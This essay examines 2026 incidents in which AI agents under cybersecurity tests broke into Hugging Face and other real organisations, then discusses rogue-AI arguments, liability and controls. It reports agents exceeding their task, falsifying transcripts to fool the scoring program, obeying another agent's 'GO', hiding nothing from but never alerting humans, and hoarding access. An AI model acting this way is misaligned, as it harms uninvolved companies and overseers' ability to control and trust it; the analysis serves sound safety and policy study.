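Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test. The next day, an agent with an impossible puzzle found a way to leave a request for help that other agents could read. Over the following five days, about 1,200 agents used this as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety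 research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any puzzle without solving it. But some had read the research paper describing the test, and they acted as if the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version did not, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records that would reveal how the scoring worked.

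On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face access keys exposed on the internet and posted them on the message board. The next day agents used such keys and previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they did so on 41 servers. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, took credentials for the company's cloud and messaging systems, and copied some private data into public datasets.

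Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff locked the agents out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. They rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. It also reported that when staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked them, so they had to use an openly available model on their own machines.

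OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were responsible. An alarm had gone off the day before because agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the break-in. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI also had a program that reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't connected it to this test. OpenAI estimates that the program would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

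### Why so many agents joined

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Whether that is a large share depends on which agents one counts.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All those OpenAI started on the test | Tens of thousands | Under 4%, if there were at least 20,000 |
| Those that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Those active on the board during the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

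Most agents never came across the message board, and others had probably finished before the attack began. The lowest share is the best estimate of how often the test led an agent to attack Hugging Face, while the highest better shows what these models did when other agents were already attacking it.

The 700 agents' judgments were not independent, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one research model. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

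The investigators could read the reasoning that the models write out before they act. They had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned learning about the scoring program or getting access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents, although some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result.

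In much of their reasoning, the agents also acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another held back from harming a real company's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission from someone with authority.

A few agents refused to take part. Others objected to particular steps, sometimes in ways that would look odd in a person. When one agent proposed politely e-mailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, the agent that had found the Hugging Face keys vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

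Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, though between three and six considered it. Those agents reasoned that reporting was not part of the task or that there was no obvious way to do it.

These findings about reasoning are less secure than those about damage, for which Hugging Face has its own log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, but it defined the scope of their investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to go through some 1,300 transcripts. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scoring program.

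### Three organisations and a false simulation

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It checked 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model had broken into real organisations. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. The instructions also did not limit where to look for the flag.

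One fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where programmers download code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the agent had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the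 computers gave the year as 2026.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the company was real and unrelated to the test.

Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of its announcement, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems right for the early steps, since the models had been told to attack something and told that nothing was real. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it had recognised in its reasoning that the company was real. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 also went too far.

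Melanie Mitchell attributed the Hugging Face break-in to engineers mistakenly leaving a route to the internet open. That explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better, because OpenAI's agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to create a route.

### The British test

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Agents using Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

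According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools, and left behind accounts that later agents could use. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' safety filters and given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. AISI evidently had nothing in place to stop them immediately.

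AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but it had already gone on for up to three days. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. It is unclear from AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, how far the models recognised that the people were real.

AISI's ten runs in 122 are about 8%, while Anthropic's six in 141,006 are about one in 23,500. The gap is probably due more to differences in access than to differences between the models. All of AISI's agents could use the internet freely, whereas many of the runs that Anthropic checked may have given the agent no way out of the test environment. Neither figure measures how often AI agents attack strangers in general, because both depend on how the testers set up the task.

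### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Many headlines called the agents rogue because nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI wanted these attacks. The journalist Eoin Higgins objects that the word excuses the companies, a risk Nguyen and colleagues also warned investigators about. His objection has some force, because OpenAI gave its agents impossible puzzles, left its monitoring program off and restarted the work after a serious warning.

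Companies can gain from blaming either their operations or the AI model. Blaming operations protects the reputation of the model, the product Anthropic sells, and blaming the model protects the managers. OpenAI did some of both. It listed its own mistakes at length and also described the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed", and both statements can be true.

A more philosophical objection comes from Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself:

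1. People who fear rogue AI imagine a system with general intelligence that carries out an instruction literally, however ruinous the result.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to ask, when the world frustrates a plan, whether the plan still makes sense.
3. So a system with general intelligence would not carry out an instruction in that way.
4. Language models can't question a plan like this. They extend whatever "plot" the text so far has set in motion.
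5. So the incidents mark the limits of the models' generality and are not cases of AI going rogue.

They add that a body, or tools for acting on the physical world, would not by itself give a model this ability. If so, the lack of a body doesn't explain the incidents or protect anyone from them.

The Hugging Face case partly fits step 4. Agents spent days on a plan that no longer made sense because they already had the flags, and nothing in their situation led them to check whether the inspection they feared existed. But some agents turned away from the plan, and Anthropic's research model stopped when its target proved to be real. Archer and Suhendra could answer that these models were extending a different plot, in which a conscientious agent refuses. But then no behaviour could count against step 4, and the argument would be little help in predicting what the next model will do.

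Step 2 assumes a lot about general intelligence. American commanders in Vietnam had it, and many of them still used body counts to measure progress. People and AI agents can be capable of questioning a plan without doing so at the right moment or acting on the answer. One of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that its attack was arguably unauthorised and could be risky, then added, "Yet goal solution."

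If the argument is right, more general models should behave better. Consistent with this, the newest of Anthropic's three models was the one that stopped, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. OpenAI has found that its models cheat in more elaborate ways as they become more capable, which suggests the opposite. An agent that breaks into a company's servers also harms the company whether or not the agent's intelligence is fully general.

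### The contractor comparison

If nearly all human security specialists with the same instructions and access would have done what the agents did, the instructions explain most of the harm. If hardly any would have, something about the agents must be part of the explanation.

A human specialist who had been told that everything on the network was simulated might well have attacked the company with the matching name at first, but most would probably have called someone after seeing live data in a working database. The malicious package is a clearer case. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on the registry, so it tried to get a phone number, then tried and failed to get money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks these steps would probably have made a human participant realize that this was no longer just a test.

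OpenAI's instructions clearly stated which method counted. A human specialist given an impossible puzzle could say so, stop work and still be paid, and would know that breaking into Hugging Face could mean prison. The agents had no comparable reason to stop. OpenAI says it is now expanding the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

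People also cheat together when they can't reach their targets and their scores matter. In 2011, state investigators in Georgia concluded that 178 teachers and principals in Atlanta's public schools had taken part in cheating on pupils' tests, many of them by correcting answers after the children had finished. So large-scale cheating by the agents isn't strange in itself. But the agents went beyond changing answers and broke into an unconnected company to find out how the marking worked, which has no parallel in the Atlanta case.

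It is unclear whether 700 specialists would have joined in. People can follow one another into far worse things, as the police battalion at Józefów did even though its men could ask to be excused. But those men were acting on orders, while the only orders at Hugging Face came from other agents.

Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s give a rough idea of how much this matters. He asked volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When a scientist gave the orders, 26 of 40 volunteers went to the highest level. In another version, the scientist left and someone who appeared to be an ordinary volunteer suggested raising the shocks, and 4 of 20 went that far. Later researchers have doubted whether all the volunteers believed the shocks were real. Still, 20% is far below the more than 90% of active agents that joined the attack.

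A group of people would find the agents' silence even harder to match. If each of 700 specialists decided independently and had a 1 in 100 chance of telling somebody outside the group, the chance that none would do so is below 0.1%. People in a conspiracy don't decide independently, so the true figure would be higher, and the teachers in Atlanta kept quiet for years. But some of them did speak, and a newspaper noticed the suspicious scores. No newspaper was watching the agents, and by their own reasoning they had no obvious person to tell.

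Nobody has run the comparison with real specialists, so it is partly guesswork. The comparison suggests that Anthropic's instructions explain much of what its agents did at first, and that OpenAI's instructions explain much less.

### Data, use or neither

No person decided to break into Hugging Face, as someone would have if a hired specialist had done it instead of the agents. According to Premise 3, something with neither a body nor intent can do harm only through faulty data or human use. If so, the break-in must have resulted from something people did earlier.

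OpenAI's mistakes explain why the attack was possible and why it lasted so long, but they are at best part of the explanation for the attack itself. OpenAI accidentally did something close to testing this by removing the opportunity and running the agents again. After heavy traffic from agents crashed the software service on 4 July, OpenAI removed the exposed credentials, closed the known routes and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. By 8 July, agents had found another way to write to one another and another route to the internet.

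Another possible cause is what the models had learned. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behavior. The research model had also been trained while an earlier message board was in use. The behavior is a data problem in a broad sense, although nobody had put it into the training. The agents developed it by trying things, some of which earned rewards, and OpenAI identified it only after the attack.

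Both halves of premise 3 apply to the Hugging Face case, but they don't explain why the agents went to Hugging Face, kept going after they had the flags, or took another agent's "GO" as permission. Some agents also gathered credentials and access that might be useful later. This makes the break-in a better example of instrumental goals than the blackmail experiments, because nobody had written the scenario in advance. None of this requires malice. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

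Anthropic's incidents fit premise 3 much better. An ordinary check of the network connections would have prevented all of them, and clearer instructions might have too. The AISI case falls in between, because the testers chose to allow internet access but had not asked for messages to strangers.

These incidents clearly meet only one of the four tests for a risk that is different in kind, which is that no person made the decision. Nobody chose to attack Hugging Face or approved any step of the attack. The harms and remedies were familiar. Criminals have been stealing credentials, copying databases and publishing booby-trapped software for decades, and the usual remedies applied, such as locking out the intruder, replacing keys and taking down the package.

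Those remedies worked, with some luck. Activity at Hugging Face had already dropped sharply early on 12 July, when a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. Anthropic's victims might never have found out if OpenAI's agents hadn't been caught first. One investigator, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one, a forecast the incidents can't support.

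### Tests and ordinary use

These agents were working under conditions that few customers would create. The safeguards were off, the agents had hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and some had enough computing time to run for days. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding computers while it works on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

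A hundredfold fall in attacks is a large improvement, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate and the number of agents. If 10% of agents attacked the surrounding computers without the safeguards, 0.1% would still do so with them, and a company that ran 10,000 agents on hacking puzzles should expect about ten attacks. Most customers don't set hacking puzzles, though, and the rate for everyday work may be far lower.

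The behaviour began on 8 May with a spreadsheet task, not a hacking puzzle. An agent in training had to complete the spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it had no permission to access. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried to force its way out through the software service and failed. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file about a protein left a note asking other agents to upload it. Notes like this grew into the first message board.

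A customer could easily make the same mistake by asking an agent for figures from a file it can't open. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that customers can use, had a minor role in the break-in at Hugging Face. One Sol agent repeated the break-in on another of the company's servers, and a second copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

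## Whether the controls on institutions work on AI systems

Nobody could fine, sack or imprison the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but governments and the public can put pressure on OpenAI, which ran them, because it has money, managers and customers. Much of what restrains an institution therefore affects an AI system only through the company that runs it.

Some controls, such as fines and prison sentences, work by threat. They influence people who care about the penalty and expect to be around to suffer it. Other controls, such as locks, prevent an act regardless of what the person wants. Threats work badly on an AI system that has no property, no career and often no memory from one task to the next, but prevention can still work.

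| Control | Effect on a company | Effect on an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Fines cut profits, and courts can jail managers | Developers can retrain a model, but the prospect of retraining may not deter it |
| Liability | The company pays for harm, so it has a reason to prevent it | None directly, because the system owns nothing |
| Licensing | The company needs permission to operate | Regulators can require tests and take the system out of use |
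| Audit | Inspectors read records and question staff | Inspectors can run the system thousands of times, but it may behave differently in tests |
| Competition | Customers can leave for a safer rival | A company may withdraw a system that customers distrust, or release one early to beat a rival |
| Loss of staff | Work stops if enough people leave | A trained model needs few people to keep it running |
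| Dissolution | A court ends the company and its assets go to others | The model survives unless somebody deletes it |

Chesterman mentions writers who would put robots on trial and punish them by reprogramming or, in extreme cases, destruction. Retraining can change how a model behaves, much as a repair fixes a faulty brake, but a penalty deters a system only if the prospect of it changes the system's behaviour beforehand. Threats could even backfire, as the threat of replacement did in Anthropic's blackmail experiments.

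AI systems can be audited more thoroughly than organisations. An auditor can put the same model in the same tempting situation a thousand times, which no bank could do with its traders. But some models recognise when they are being tested, and the sleeper-agent experiments suggest that a developer could hide a model's behaviour from an auditor.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that familiar kinds of control can cope. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their argument goes roughly like this:

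1. AI does most of its good and harm when people put it to use, so a laboratory breakthrough changes little by itself.
2. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are costly.
3. Before an organisation trusts a system with important decisions, the system has to do well at less important ones.
4. So people will have time to find faults, and regulators will have time to write rules.
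5. People can limit the power they give AI systems, however capable the systems become.
6. So people and organisations can stay in control without drastic measures.

They support step 2 with a review of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to benefit from it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

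Adoption has sped up since then. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites census figures showing that, among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. A company counts as a user however little it uses AI, so this is only modest evidence against step 2.

For step 5, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls from other kinds of engineering to relying on a person to approve every action. They expect that approval would become a formality or that careful firms would lose out to careless ones. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a set limit, and "least privilege" means giving a system only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. These controls don't depend on whether the system has goals or what those goals are.

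Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of market pressure and regulation working together is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety explains much of this pattern, though a few companies are too small a sample to establish that. Their counterexample is social media companies, which have faced less pressure because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, whereas the cause of a car crash is easy to trace.

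The essay leaves out military AI, which has its own dynamics and much secrecy, and this is a large omission for anyone worried about armies that need fewer soldiers. The essay also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown AI beating elite debaters at changing opinions, but this does not contradict the prediction, which was about actions.

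After the incidents of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve in fields such as hacking.

The first admission affects the argument most. Steps 1 to 3 protect people by slowing a system's move from the laboratory into use, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, the stage that was supposed to filter out dangerous systems.

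Kapoor and Narayanan still defend much of their view. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They consider control an unsolved problem and call for research, usable tools and standards for how AI companies run themselves. They would spend extra money on controlling agents before spending it on improving the agents' aims. They also argue that the incidents fit their prediction of gradual change, since the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

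This is right about Hugging Face, whose own staff caught the intruders. It is less reassuring about Anthropic's incidents, because warnings of this kind help only if somebody is looking for them, and those incidents went unreported until the company searched its records.

### The argument from checkpoints

Some sceptics accept that a superintelligent AI could have bad aims but think people would have many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as a series of checkpoints at which people decide whether to build such a system, hand over the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, or give it access to weapons of mass destruction. People could also switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's chairman, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He has since become more worried, mainly about malicious use.

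Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would fail against a superintelligence. It could earn money on financial markets, gain control of weapons by hacking, and store backups in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. But their reasoning depends on defining superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including persuasion and planning, so it has little bearing on systems that are good at hacking and poor at much else. Checkpoints should work considerably better against those systems.

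They consider the decision whether to build the system a more promising point of control, although it depends on people recognising the danger in time and agreeing to stop. New abilities sometimes surprise a model's own developers, and companies under commercial pressure have a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. By September 2026, according to The Indian Express, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all calling for slower development, but such calls do not bind competitors.

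At a small checkpoint in June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue despite an alarm, even though no superintelligence had deceived them. The argument shows that people will have opportunities to intervene, but a separate argument is needed to show that they will take them.

### Laws that depend on intent

Many crimes require a guilty state of mind, so the laws against them are hard to apply to AI systems if those systems have none. Simpler software already raised this problem. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread faster than he had planned and infected some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet, according to *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026). Morris said he hadn't meant to crash anything. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that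 prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission but not that he meant to damage them.

That reasoning worked because a person had intended the first step. American law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and take information from it. If a company sends an employee to do this, a court can convict both. In the Hugging Face case, nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the access. Some AI agents wrote that they lacked permission, but the law doesn't treat an agent as an employee or as someone who can commit a crime. A company could therefore face less criminal risk from reckless software than from a reckless employee who did the same damage.

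In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the lawyers Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI systems by objective standards, which are based on conduct instead of a state of mind. The law already does this in some areas. A driver who brakes too late may be negligent whatever he was thinking, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective kettle even if it took care. Courts can also presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions. For Ayres and Balkin, applying such standards to an AI system means applying them to the people and companies behind it.

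Ayres and Balkin's clearest example is defamation. An American politician who sues a newspaper must show that it knew a story was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The rule exists so that people aren't too frightened to discuss public affairs. A chatbot can't be frightened into silence, so they see no reason to give it the same protection and would treat its false accusations more like product defects. In copyright cases, they would ask whether the AI company had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying across all its system's outputs.

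Britain has made a similar change for companies. It was hard to convict the company that owned the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* of manslaughter because prosecutors had to find one senior enough person who was personally guilty. Since 2008, British courts have been able to convict a company if a gross failure of care in how it organised its work caused a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure.

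Objective standards would let courts deal with the Hugging Face attack without deciding whether AI has intentions. Deciding what counts as reasonable care is hard when the technology keeps changing. It would be fairly easy in this case, because OpenAI hadn't connected its own monitoring program to the test. It would be harder if an agent caused harm in a way no known precaution would have caught. Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, avoids that question but might discourage some useful work.

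### Identifying agents and making them answerable

Liability also requires knowing whose agent did the damage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical man whose AI assistant offers to fix his slow internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' models and recruits some small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Nobody can say which agent authorised this, and the small agents no longer exist.

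They distinguish two kinds of identity the law might need to establish. "Thin" identity connects each action to the person or company responsible for the agent. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as something with stable goals that a penalty could affect. Establishing thin identity is a real problem. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the company didn't know whose they were.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity won't be enough, because agents make many decisions that no person sees. To solve both problems, they propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each official action would need a secure digital certificate, so investigators could trace the action to the A-corp and its owners. An AI manager would hold the certificate and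 could give limited permissions to other agents.

The A-corp is also supposed to make AI systems respond to the law. Almost any long-term goal needs money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both. An AI manager would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since others might waste the money or get the A-corp sued. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like single agents. They would avoid breaking the law because paying damages would leave them with fewer resources, whether or not they were conscious or cared about the law.

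How well this works depends on how much an A-corp can lose. Suppose one could gain $1,000 by using a network illegally, with a 5% chance that a court would order it to pay $1 million. If it owns only $10,000, it can lose no more than that, so its expected penalty is $500 and it would profit on average from breaking the law. The expected penalty would exceed the gain only if it owned more than $20,000. The law could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, as it does for some human businesses.

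A penalty can also deter an AI system only if the system's goals last long enough for the penalty to affect them. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to finish a puzzle, and a court case months later would not have affected that goal. Arbel and colleagues could reply that an AI manager with longer-term goals would keep such agents under control. But controlling the manager would still require someone to understand its goals.

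The proposal would also expose AI systems to competition for survival, because the A-corps best at keeping their resources would outlast the rest, as happens among ordinary companies. The absence of such competition had reassured Zador, LeCun and Boudry.

### Companies with nobody in charge

The law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2017) about companies that software would control with no human in charge. He built on a legal route that another law professor, Shawn Bayern, had described (both are quoted in Yampolskiy's *Human Indignity*, 2018). A person sets up a limited liability company as its only member, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraws. The program, which doesn't have to be intelligent, then controls a company that can own property, make contracts and hire people.

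LoPucki thought somebody might do this to fund terrorism, to support a cause, out of curiosity or to avoid liability. He saw three reasons to fear the result:

- *Ruthlessness.* A program may lack the sympathy that would make almost any human controller stop at some point.
- *No deterrence.* A government can threaten to jail the person who runs a company, and friends can shame her, but nobody would be running this one.
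- *Copying.* A new company can cost as little as $70 and take an hour to set up. If copies exist in three countries, closing one leaves the other two.

An AI system would face obstacles to running a company that has no members. Many American states base their rules on a model law that dissolves a company after 90 days without members, and lawyers disagree about whether the founding agreement can override this. Banks also ask who owns and controls a company before they open an account. In 2017 no software could have run a business for long, but AI agents are much more capable now.

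The claim about ruthlessness is also too general. Developers train many current models to refuse harmful requests, while human controllers have often been very ruthless. The claims about deterrence and copying are stronger, because they don't depend on the program's character.

Yampolskiy adds that such companies could grow rich simply by waiting, since a million dollars invested for 150 years at past rates of return would become $1.6 trillion. That figure assumes a return of about 10% a year before inflation. With inflation at 3%, the sum would be worth about $19 billion in today's money. It also assumes that the company pays no tax, never loses its savings and is never shut down by a government. He doubts that countries will change their laws to keep AI systems out of companies, because so many would have to act together.

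Chesterman is less pessimistic about the law because states decide whether to grant legal personality. He thinks most legal systems could grant it to AI systems, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. If a driverless car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell a victim to sue the car, which might own nothing. Commerce doesn't require the change, since software can already make trades and contracts for people without being a legal person.

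He would instead require developers to make systems traceable, supervise them strictly and set money aside to cover harm. He is open to putting AI systems inside companies if the limits on liability are transparent, so his position is closer to that of Arbel and colleagues than his paper's title suggests. They disagree mainly about whether penalties aimed at an AI system would change what it does or just protect the people behind it.

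The agents in the 2026 incidents broke into companies without owning anything or having any legal standing, so preventing algorithmic entities would not have stopped them.

### Switching off and winding up

An AI agent is easy to switch off when a single organisation runs it, controls the machines it runs on, knows that it is doing harm and wants to stop it. AISI stopped its agents quickly once it noticed what they were doing, but noticing took up to three days.

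Copies can make an AI system much harder to shut down. When Robert Morris realised in 1988 how fast his self-copying program was spreading, he and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed the message. Turning off the computer where he had released it would not have stopped the other copies, and some institutions disconnected themselves from the internet for days. AI models can spread more simply, because some developers publish them for anyone to download and can't recall them afterwards. The largest models need many specialised chips, so a stolen copy would be difficult to run in secret, but smaller models run on ordinary computers.

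But copies of an AI system are easier to control when one company runs them all. No regulator could remove every reckless human driver with one order. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, the company took its whole American fleet off the road within days.

Economic dependence makes people reluctant to switch off a system even when they can. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might embed itself in power grids and banks so that disconnecting it would cause chaos. People can come to depend this heavily on ordinary software without any such plan. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. If hospitals and banks depended as heavily on one AI model, officials would hesitate to withdraw it over a suspected fault. Keeping a second supplier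 and staff who can do the work by hand would make it easier to decide to withdraw the model.

Dissolving a company does similar harm. In 2002 an American jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed. The firm fell apart within months, even though most of its roughly 85,000 employees worldwide had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Still, the firm's collapse did end the organisation, because its people left for other jobs.

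Dissolving an AI company might not disperse its most dangerous asset, the trained model. In a bankruptcy, creditors would normally want the model sold, and a buyer less careful than the developer could start running it straight away.

Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the models it had developed using their pictures. For an AI system, such an order is the closest equivalent to dissolving an institution, but it works only if the company finds and deletes every copy.

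### What governments and companies have done

The official responses to the 2026 incidents have mostly put pressure on companies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, as PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports. The agency wants marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about agents that entered corporate and government systems without authorisation.

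The request for marketing materials makes sense because the FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so the problem of intent largely disappears. But a law about how businesses treat consumers is poorly suited to an attack on a stranger's servers. The agency also can't usually fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It normally has to obtain an order and can then seek fines if the company breaks it.

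Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC reportedly plans to question top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. No court has yet decided whether the companies broke the law.

Regulators also depend on companies to tell them what has happened. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and announced a new system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express. The disclosures and the new system are useful, but the company decides what to look for and what to report.

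Public documents suggest that many large companies say little about AI risks. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They used a language model to search 539 documents for mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. They estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of about eight points either way. This implies a figure of roughly 65% for companies ranked below the top 100.

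Companies that mentioned risks mostly chose familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers didn't intend. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power or competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both among the most severe risks.

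The study measures what companies admit in public, and a company could manage a risk well without mentioning it. The researchers gathered nearly all the documents in early 2026, before the summer's incidents. The sample didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was a listed company.

Saeri and colleagues want every large company to report on a standard list of risks, and compare this with climate reporting. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European firms. Emissions are much easier to measure than the chance that an AI agent will attack a stranger, so companies could more easily satisfy an AI reporting rule with vague statements.
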